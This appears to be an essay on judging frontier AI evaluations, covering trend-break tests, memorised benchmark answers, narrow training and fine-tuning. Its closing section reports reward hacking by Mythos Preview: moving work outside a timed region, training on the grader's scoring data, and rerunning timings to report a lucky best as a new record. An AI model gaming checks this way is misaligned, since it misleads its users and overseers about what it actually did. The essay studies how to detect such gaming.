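Mythos Preview is a good case for asking whether a model itself has departed from the trend, because Anthropic and several outsiders tried to measure the departure. Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many tests into one ability figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the original index using the method of Ho and colleagues. The method also estimates each test's difficulty and how steeply scores on it rise with ability, so models can be compared even if they took different tests.

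Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal. Few models and tests link the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns that its figures are not comparable with Epoch's. Both versions assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than the index predicted and worse on a test of identifying locations from images. A large gain in one field can therefore raise the index without a similar gain elsewhere.

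To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the index over time for those of its own models that set a new high. It then chooses a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic tried breakpoints at the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

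This range is wide because the later line is fitted to very little data. Growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference is in the later slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months and depends on one new model. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been roughly half as steep.

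#### Too few hard tests

Anthropic also had trouble determining Mythos Preview's position on the scale, because most of its tests were too easy. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, a few lucky guesses or faulty questions can change its estimated ability a lot. On a test with 200 questions and a steepness of 1, a model that answers 199 correctly comes out 1.40 higher in ability than one that answers 196. That is about the same as the difference between a model that answers 160 correctly and one that answers 100.

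Anthropic describes the error bars on the model's score as quite large. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests, and also removed groups of tests and models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of tests, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the result.

The method can produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never accelerated, the method still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise someone's confidence that progress had accelerated from 50% to only about 72%. In real data up to 2025, they found a ratio of 1.95 with a break in April 2024, just under the 2 they required for a detection. Anthropic's data and procedure are different, so the 38%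 does not apply exactly. But a ratio of 1.86 alone would be weak evidence, and the 4.3 depends on where Anthropic put the break.

#### A step or a faster pace

A bend that ends at a single high point could mean that progress has sped up, or that one model made a one-off gain. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Anthropic put it only 1.0 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. The trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of it and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

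Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so whatever improved Mythos Preview had not improved every model Anthropic was making. This fits a one-off gain somewhat better than a lasting faster pace. But Opus 4.7 appeared too soon for Anthropic to have used Mythos Preview much in building it, so it cannot show that the faster pace had ended.

The distinction matters most for AI research, where people fear that models will speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic adopted the slope ratio as a way to rule this out, since AI can't be causing an acceleration if there isn't one. Once the bend appeared, Anthropic had to look for its cause, so it interviewed the people involved. It concluded that human research, without significant help from the models then available, explained the gains it could identify. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic regards the research as sensitive,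 though it gave external reviewers more detail.

### How large outsiders think the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

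*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about a month earlier, found a much smaller lead. It pooled the cybersecurity results then available and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead, and no more than 2.6 months ahead at the 90th percentile. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months. The analysis also noted that a model's first full completion of a network-attack simulation may look like a bigger advance than it was, because Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps.

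Two differences in the evidence explain much of this disagreement. Some of the early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview from before its April release. Epoch AI found that this version was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who considered the models equal were partly describing the earlier version. The tests had also become too easy. The earlier analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that scores on CyberGym can barely rise further because of unclear instructions. Newer tests that leave more room for higher scores, including ExploitBench, separated the models clearly.

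Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the better one for skill at writing attacks, though its lower end is only three months. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the jump in it is much less certain. Companies using Mythos Preview reported a surge of newly discovered flaws, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

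*How good is Mythos?* put the model's general ability one to two months ahead of the trend, with ranges extending from one month behind to 4.5 months ahead. Anthropic's own chart suggested five to seven months ahead. The estimates differ partly because Anthropic compared the model only with its own earlier models, while the independent analysis included other companies' as well. Part of the bend in Anthropic's chart may be the company catching up with its competitors. The wider comparison is more useful for estimating danger, since an attacker can choose any company's model.

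The independent analysis also dated the models inconsistently. It used the public release date for the other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which had not been generally released. Dating them all the same way would have moved Mythos Preview closer to the trend. Even a shift of a few weeks matters here, because the whole estimate is only a month or two.

### The length of cybersecurity tasks

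Another way to avoid saturated percentages is to measure ability by how long tasks take a human. AISI estimates how long each of its cybersecurity tasks would take an expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Task length has no maximum, so AISI can keep tracking progress after a percentage score would have saturated, provided it has hard enough tasks.

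In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

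Other estimates of the trend before these two models are similar. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time for cybersecurity of 5.7 months when measured since 2024 and 9.8 months when measured since 2019. The number of months a model is ahead of trend therefore depends on which trend one uses, and the trends have become steeper.

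Leaving out any one earlier model only moves AISI's 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the results do not depend on a single model. They are much less reliable for the longest tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could establish that it was above the trend but not how far above.

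AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that models stay comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a length. The resulting trend understates what the newest models can do, particularly since they benefit most from larger budgets.

### Checks for a real break

The most useful check is often simply to rerun the older model with the same harness, token limit, reasoning effort, number of attempts and scoring as the newer one. If the older model's score rises too, only the remaining gap is due to the new model. Testers should also name the version they tested, as the confusion over Mythos Preview shows.

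Testers should then change the measure. For a long task, they can report success at each step as well as completion of the whole. For a set of questions, they can convert percentages into ability estimates and report easy and hard questions separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks, as well as trying different prompts and looking for evidence that the mechanism inside the model has changed. If the jump disappears on a smooth measure, testers can use that measure to forecast. In the 32-step example, another gain of 1.69 in ability would raise completion from 52% to about 89%.

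If the jump survives, the developer should check whether it fits the earlier trend. It should fit that trend to earlier models only, including other companies' models, and date them all in the same way. It should publish a predicted range before it tests the new model. It should also try different breakpoints and repeat the analysis with each test left out in turn, because a break that depends on one test or one choice of date is not strong evidence that the new model differs in kind from earlier ones. Anthropic ran a useful version of this check by recalculating its index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

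None of this works if the new model gets nearly everything right. The developer then needs harder tests, and it has to give them to the older models too, because a test that only the newest model has taken cannot show a jump. The developer also needs results from later models to tell a one-off jump from faster progress. The jump was a one-off if the next few releases stay about the same distance above the old trend, and progress has sped up if that distance keeps growing.

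## Ruling out memorised answers

Suppose the photographs in the bicycle test came from a repair forum whose pages were in the training data of the model that scored 80 but not of the one that scored 15. The whole difference in scores could then come from recall. Premise 2 is that a model used the tested skill to produce its answers, and this kind of contamination is the most familiar reason the premise might be false. Testers therefore need to estimate how many of the answers were in a model's training data and how much of its score comes from recalling them.

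### How a model can already have the answer

In the simplest case, the training data contain a question with its answer, and the model repeats the answer. This earns full marks on the leaked questions regardless of the model's skill, but doesn't help on the others. It also fails if the tester changes a question so that the correct answer is different, for example by altering a photograph to show a different broken part.

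More often the training data contain a near-copy, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a forum thread about the same bicycle. Near-copies raise a score less reliably than exact copies, because the model has to connect them with the question, but they still help when the question is lightly reworded. Recalling near-copies and knowing the subject differ only by degree, since a mechanic who has read a thousand threads about worn chains has learned something about chains. The score misleads when the model does much better on the test's own questions than on other questions of the same kind.

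A model with web access can also find the answer during the test, even if its training data are clean. Testers can limit this problem by running the test again without the tools. The problem isn't confined to general tests, since Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview search tools in its knowledge-based biology evaluations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, the company blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and marked answers wrong when they were confirmed to have come from such a site. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, so looked-up answers probably added no more than about eight points. Legitimate research would account for some of that gain.

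### How much leakage it would take

A simple formula relates leakage to the score. Let m be the share of items the model has memorised and s its true score on the rest:

observed score = m + (1 − m)s

A model that has memorised the leaked items on a test gets all of them right, plus a fraction s of the others, where s is its true score. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak models most. If a tenth of the bicycle test leaked, a model with a true score of 15% would get 23.5%, and one with a true score of 80% would get 82%.

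Solving for m gives the leak needed to explain a given score:

m = (observed score − s) / (1 − s)

Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the experts scored 22.1%. If the model would have done no better than the experts without memorised answers, then m, the share of questions with memorised answers, would have to be at least (0.574 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) ≈ 0.45, or about 146 of the 322 questions. A large part of the test, not just a few questions quoted on a website, would have to be in the training data or accessible to the model.

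The figure depends on several assumptions:

- The model gets every memorised question right. If recall worked only 80% of the time, about 61% of the questions would have to be memorised.
- The memorised questions are as hard for the model as the others. If it would have failed all of them without recall, 35% would be enough.
- The rest of the score is genuine, with no help from narrow training or flaws in the scoring.

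A smaller leak could still exaggerate the model's lead. The true score would be about 53% if 10% of the questions had leaked, and about 40% if 29% had leaked. Both scores are well above the experts' average.

Memorisation could explain newer models' scores only if even more of the test had leaked. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored about 61%, excluding refused questions. A model that would otherwise score 22.1% would have to have memorised half the test to reach that score. OpenAI's model scored about the same on an updated version that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on those shortcuts, but weaker evidence against memorisation if the two versions share much of their material.

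Testers can sometimes estimate m directly. Anthropic suspected that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, had leaked into its training data. It ran Mythos Preview with no tools and no thinking before the answer, and the model got 24.0% right. Some of the longer responses showed deduction, so Anthropic looked only at the short ones. Of these, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic treated as a better upper limit on memorisation. With m = 0.151, the formula lowers the model's full score only from 86.9% to 84.6%, so the leak explains little of the result.

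### Markers and overlap searches

Test makers can try to prevent leaks by putting a unique sequence of characters, often called a canary string, in every file of a test. Developers are supposed to remove any document containing it before training. This guards against accidental copying of the original files into training data, provided that developers filter strictly. It does not stop someone from quoting a question without the string, and it doesn't cover the public material the question was based on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also recommends password protection for published tests.

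Developers can also search their training data for the test. Anthropic discards training images whose perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image's appearance, matches that of a test image. For CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, it also searched for exact matches of distinctive answers. It found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the data, even though it had filtered out the images. It also found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test that draws on university exams and textbooks. Anthropic could not determine how much this had helped the model, so it left the MMMU-Pro score out of its report.

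Searching the training data for exact copies of test questions misses paraphrases, so finding no match does not prove that the model never saw the questions. A match doesn't prove that the model memorised the answer either, because models cannot recite most of what they were trained on. Outsiders also cannot check the result, since only the developer has the data.

### Rewritten questions

Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv items by hand to test whether exposure had affected the scores. A rewritten item might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest, which changes the correct answer but keeps the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. If they had been relying on memorised answers, their scores would have fallen.

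This is good evidence against large-scale verbatim recall, but it could miss a moderate amount. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction m of the items and would score s without recall. If rewriting removes all benefit from recall, the score falls from m + (1 − m)s to s, a drop of m(1 − s). For a model that would score 85% without recall, memorising 40% of the items would cause a drop of only six points. On 100 items, chance can hide a drop that small, and so can rewritten questions that are slightly easier than the originals. Rewriting also doesn't remove any advantage from familiarity with the chart or source article.

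The same check would be much more powerful on the virology test. If Mythos Preview's true score were 22.1% and the rest came from recall, it would lose about 35 points on rewritten questions, and a sample of 50 would probably be enough to detect the drop. Virologists would have to write and check the new versions, because changing one detail of an experiment can change the right answer in ways that non-virologists would miss. This would still take much less work than writing the original test.

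### Memorised solutions in coding tests

The best-documented case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The problems come from open-source projects, so the official repairs are public.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and the later software version that introduced it. This information appeared to come from the project's release notes. The model had information that the task was supposed to withhold, though it hadn't necessarily memorised the repair itself.

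OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had the official repair for each task and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. A second model graded how much task-specific detail each model revealed, and OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced repairs or task descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one repair, including line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

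This proves that leaks occurred, but not what share of tasks they affected. A model may also recall a repair when prompted persistently but fail to use it in an ordinary attempt.

The audit also found a fault that lowers scores. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. A model can fail these tasks with a correct solution of its own but pass them if it remembers the official fix. Once models can solve most of the sound tasks, further gains increasingly reflect exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder leaks, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

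#### The filter for Mythos Preview

Six weeks after the audit, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the official repair and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. The checker looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task on which the checker flagged any model's solution, and scored the models again. At the checker's main setting, this removed 8–15% of each of three coding tests, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

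*How good is Mythos?* disputes this for SWE-bench Verified. The audit identified about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, which suggests that a model without memorised answers or luck should score at most about 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than 50 of the flawed tasks. The 83.6% limit is not firm, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated name. But Mythos Preview is unlikely to have passed that many flawed tasks by guessing, so recall probably contributed to its score.

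A filter can miss the effect of memorisation if the checker overlooks many memorised solutions. Suppose a model has memorised 30 of 100 tasks and can solve 60% of the rest, so it scores 72%. If the checker finds only half of the memorised tasks, the model still scores 67% on the remaining 85, and the tester may conclude that recall hardly mattered. *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which Anthropic's method could mistake gains that came entirely from recall for real ones. It also notes that the checker gave higher memorisation probabilities on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, although the makers of Pro chose its problems to reduce leakage. Either Pro had leaked more than people thought, or the checker's estimates were unreliable.

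Even so, recall is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in coding. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 53.4%. For leakage alone to produce that difference, Mythos Preview would have to have memorised about 52% of the tasks, even if Opus 4.6 had memorised none. Anthropic also reports gains on internal tests that were not in any training data. Most likely, the model is a much better programmer than its predecessor and its score on SWE-bench Verified is still too high.

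*How good is Mythos?* suggests a more direct check that anyone with access to the model can try. The tester gives the model a problem description without the code and asks for the solution, or gives it the first sentence of a task and asks for the rest.

### New and private questions

Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by using questions written after the model's training data cutoff. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the cutoff for Mythos Preview, so the model cannot have memorised the problems or their solutions. It scored 97.6% without tools, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. It may have seen similar older problems, but human contestants prepare with those too.

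New questions rule out memorisation only for a while, because the next model's training data may include them. They may also be easier or harder than the old questions, so testers should give them to an earlier model too, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI built its replacement for ExploitBench from software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. A recent disclosure date does not completely rule out recall, because a repair can appear in public code before anyone announces the flaw. In the same test, Astra also found and used two flaws that had not been disclosed at all, which OpenAI had to begin reporting to the software's maintainers. This result is more convincing because no published account of those flaws existed for the model to remember.

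Test makers can also keep their questions private, as Dyno Therapeutics has done with its RNA sequences. This keeps the questions away from programs that collect web pages for training, but people can still leak them. Anyone who took Dyno's test could have described it to someone else. Every test run also sends the questions to the model, so the test maker needs the developer to promise not to train on them.

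Keeping a test private also stops outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Anyone could inspect the problems and official fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI could publish examples of the flaws it found. Faults in a private test may go unnoticed for years. A reasonable compromise is to show independent reviewers all the questions in confidence and publish a small sample.

### Results that nobody has published

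Someone may still be able to piece together the answer to a private question from public sources. Unpublished experimental results are better protected, because the answer comes from a measurement that only a few people have seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes one such test, Bio-Probe. According to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the results publicly. The model receives the experimental context and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it.

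Knowing a great deal of published biology can help a model do well on Bio-Probe, but the model still has to apply that knowledge to a case whose outcome it has not read. The test therefore separates recall from prediction much better than a quiz does.

Bio-Probe's main weakness is its small size. A model that guessed yes or no at random would get 15 or more of the 21 hypotheses right about 4% of the time. Several results also come from the same academic, so they may resemble one another and provide less evidence than 21 independent cases. Scientists tend to test ideas they expect to work, so a model that always predicted success might score well. OpenAI could check for this by comparing the model's score with what it would get by always predicting success, and with the scores of biologists who had not seen the results. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, which is appropriate for a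 test this small.

Developers can go further by testing the model's proposals in a new experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests of proteins designed with GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that in one experiment the model had to propose new sequences for small proteins that attach to a target. For three unpublished protein shapes, 14 of 107 designs attached. Two successful designs for the same shape differed at 44 positions, which OpenAI presents as a sign that the model was not just memorising.

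The success rate was much higher for proteins that were already known, with 109 of 189 designs attaching. Recall may explain the difference, or the unpublished shapes may have been harder. Success rates varied widely even among the known proteins, from 75 of 88 designs for one target to 8 of 59 for another. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to compare known and unpublished proteins of similar difficulty. All of these figures come from the company, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the study.

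### When memorised knowledge is still dangerous

Showing that a model remembered its answers refutes the claim that it reasoned its way to them, but is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless. A model that learned from a forum how to repair a slipping bicycle chain can still help a beginner fix one. Rare knowledge about making weapons could help an attacker in the same way, particularly if it would otherwise have to be gathered from thousands of specialist articles.

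Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists try to use Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic biological or chemical attacks and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. The specialists reported that the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but was poor at producing new ideas and at telling workable plans from unworkable ones.

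The memorisation objection is stronger for novel weapons (CB-2) than for known ones (CB-1). Evidence that a model can only retrieve and combine published work counts strongly against its having reached CB-2. For a known weapon, though, retrieving and combining published work may be much of the help that a person with basic training needs.

What the model memorised also matters. A model that has learned why an experiment fails can help someone, unlike one that has learned only which option is correct on a particular multiple-choice question. Testers can tell the two apart by removing the answer options and describing the same problem as a confused beginner would. If the model still gives the right advice, it helps the beginner just as much whether it worked out the advice or remembered it.

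## Ruling out narrow training and exploited scoring

A model can score highly without having memorised any answers if its developer trained it heavily for that kind of test, or if it exploited a flaw in the scoring program. Premise 2 may be false in either case. Specialised training does give the model a real, though perhaps narrow, ability, whereas exploiting the scorer can earn it points for work it never did.

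### Three kinds of specialised training

The maker of the bicycle model could have prepared it for the town's test in several ways. It could have trained the model on the test's format by showing it pictures of broken lawnmowers, boilers and sewing machines and always asking for a fault and a repair. It could have trained the model on tasks that closely resemble the test, using thousands of other photographs of faulty bicycles. Or it could have trained the model to do what the town fears, by having it coach simulated beginners through whole rebuilds and rewarding it whenever the bicycle worked.

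Format training makes a high score weaker evidence of broad ability, because some of the points come from having learned what kind of answer earns marks. Practice on similar photographs has the same effect. The model may recognise every fault that is clearly visible in a photograph but be unable to help a beginner who describes a grinding noise.

If a model was trained heavily on rebuilds, its success at them is little evidence of broad ability. But the training doesn't weaken the evidence of danger, because it explains where the ability came from without giving any reason to doubt it. Even if the model is useless at everything else, it can coach a beginner through a rebuild. Similarly, a model that can do only one hazardous step, such as turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, can do that step for anyone who can manage the rest.

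The more closely a test resembles the harmful work, the less reassuring it is that a model scored well because it was trained for the test. Training on questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test only gives a model practice at answering questions, but training on problems like those in ExploitBench gives it practice at writing attacks.

### How much practice can raise a score

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that developers distort comparisons between models when they use knowledge about tests during training, for example by adding question-and-answer templates to the data or choosing data by its effect on test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

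Researchers tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. After adjusting for the computing power used in training, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems. This shrank the difference between older and newer models to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance.

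Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap themselves. They gave some of the older models this practice, which raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. They then took two other tests, on which newer models had no lead, and rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models now led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The underlying questions had not changed, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

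These models are old and small by 2026 standards, but later work found a similar effect in models trained to reason. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math, an open mathematics model, with versions that other groups had trained further. In published scores, the further-trained versions of the larger Qwen2.5-Math model led it by about 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel gave each model one problem with its answer to teach it the format. They then had it attempt the test questions repeatedly and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often, without using the official answers. Afterward, the average lead almost disappeared.

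Practising on the test's own questions could inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of one test and scored them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. One improved model, trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead even after every model had practised. Specialised training can therefore add ability that a little practice on the test does not.

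### Telling narrow gains from general ones

Equal practice also works as a check on a new model. Suppose the town gives both bicycle models the same course of photographs, and the older one rises from 15 to 70 while the newer one rises from 80 to 82. The gap shrinks from 65 points to 12, so unequal preparation could explain about four-fifths of the jump. The newer model is still just as good at bicycles, but the result suggests that it is a smaller advance over its predecessor than the original scores implied, and that the older model needed only a short course to perform similarly. If both models had ended near 100, the town would have learned less, because the test could no longer separate them.

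*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this method to 61 models and 24 tests. Before the extra practice, two tests ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. Afterwards they did so about 88% of the time (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Much of the disagreement between tests therefore came from unequal preparation.

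The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models. Outsiders usually can't train those models, but a developer can give its own previous model the same course of training as its new one.

#### Related tasks and new formats

A model that has really learned about bicycles should also do better on problems its maker didn't train it for, such as written complaints from customers. Testers should choose these problems and keep them from the developer until training is over. For example, Mythos Preview found twice as many of the key insights as Opus 4.6 on the unpublished machine-learning problem that outside testers set. Anthropic describes the improvement over Opus 4.6 on Dyno's RNA task, also unpublished, as moderate. Mythos Preview's gains were therefore not limited to well-known tests, though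 two tasks are too few to tell how general they were.

An improvement on related tasks doesn't prove that the developer had no particular test in mind. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers chose training documents by their similarity to examples from standard tests. The resulting models matched models trained with about 2.1 times as much computing power on data selected by an established method. They still matched or beat the comparison models when the researchers selected data using one set of tests and scored the models on another. Training aimed at a test can thus produce fairly general gains, so a tester should care more about how far the gains extend than about whether the developer aimed for them.

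Rewording a problem or removing the answer options helps to detect narrow skill as well as memorised answers. Testers can also vary the difficulty, for example by combining two faults in one bicycle. The model's skill is probably narrow if its score falls sharply after a superficial change while an older model and a few mechanics do about as well as before.

#### Asking the developer

A developer can settle some of these questions by disclosing what it trained on. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of tests for shared passages, near-copies and similar meaning. This check can find training tasks that closely resemble a test item, but it could easily miss training on a test's format alone.

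Evaluators should therefore also ask which kinds of task the developer rewarded during training, whether test scores guided its choice of data, and how often it ran the test while building the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures reward hacking by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that information about a test can reach a model through repeated use of the test, even if no question enters the training data. A developer that keeps whichever version scores best is slowly fitting its model to the test.

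Some evaluators already consider how a model was trained. When METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it cited the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's training incentives. But outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of the training.

### Where the gains in computer intrusion came from

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks recent gains in AI models' hacking ability are mainly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming, not the result of explicit training for attacks. On AISI's expert-level security tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had succeeded 52.4% of the time.

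This view fits the fact that two rival companies reached about the same level within weeks of each other. It also fits the similar pace at which models have mastered longer tasks in security and in software, which AISI describes as related to security but broader. However, both companies could have added security exercises to their training at about the same time.

Some estimates of Mythos Preview's lead suggest otherwise, because Epoch AI found a much larger lead in writing attacks than *How good is Mythos?* found in general ability. A security-specific gain would explain the difference, but so would the estimates' different tests and methods. AISI's view is plausible, but nobody has proved it without information about what the companies trained on.

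If AISI is right, leaving attacks out of training won't be enough to stop a developer's models from getting better at intrusion, and other companies' models will probably gain the same skills as they get better at programming. If specialised training was responsible, developers have more control over whether their models gain these skills. The answer matters a great deal for forecasts but much less for how dangerous these two models are now, because they can carry out the attacks either way.

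### Fine-tuning as elicitation

A model that has had no practice may score far below what it could do. Some of the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study scored no better than random guessing until they practised, then gained ten points or more. Wang and Heckel found the same problem on a clinical test where models diagnose patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. Models that did poorly at first became about as accurate as human doctors after the two-step training, which needed no special medical dataset. If a low score on a test for weapons knowledge had the same cause, a developer might mistake it for evidence of safety.

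Some people want developers to fine-tune models for hazardous tasks before judging them safe. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies underestimate risk when they don't test these specialised versions. When the post appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing them, and the author found limited evidence that it was doing so. One commenter recalled that the people who started this kind of safety testing in 2022 all expected it to include fine-tuning eventually.

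The concern is strongest for models whose weights are public, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train them further. It also applies if someone might steal the weights, or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. An attacker who can only send prompts to a model with safeguards has fewer options, so test results from a fine-tuned version may overstate the danger from that attacker.

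The developer's choice of training data also affects whether a lone attacker could get the same result. The attacker probably could if a few thousand examples from public sources were enough for the model to pass, but probably not if the developer hired fifty virologists to write lessons. A model's failure after serious, well-funded fine-tuning is much better evidence of safety than its failure as released.

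Fine-tuning a model for a hazardous task also makes it more dangerous, and the developer then has to guard it. For the most sensitive biology tasks, a developer may reasonably substitute harmless ones. But a developer that skips fine-tuning shouldn't treat the released model's low score as the limit of what anyone could get the model to do.

### Exploited scoring in Mythos Preview's tests

Anthropic found two kinds of reward hacking by Mythos Preview that it had not seen before in its AI research tests. In one task, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the other, it had to build a program that forecasts a series of numbers. It found the data the grader would use for scoring and trained the program on that data.

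Anthropic used software to check every transcript for cheating, refusals and technical faults, excluded runs with such problems from the final scores, and had people review all the highest-scoring runs. This protects a best score well, because an exploit that the software missed could raise that score only in a top-scoring run, which a person would review. An average is harder to protect because exploits in lower-scoring runs can also raise it, and Anthropic relied on its software to find those.

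A model can also exploit random variation in its scores. When an Anthropic user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster, it finished the job and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which timed the same code again. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. Anthropic describes the record as roughly two standard deviations from the norm. If the timings follow a bell curve, a result at least that fast occurs by luck about once in 44 runs. A tester can prevent this by timing the finished program again and ignoring the model's own measurements.

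### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

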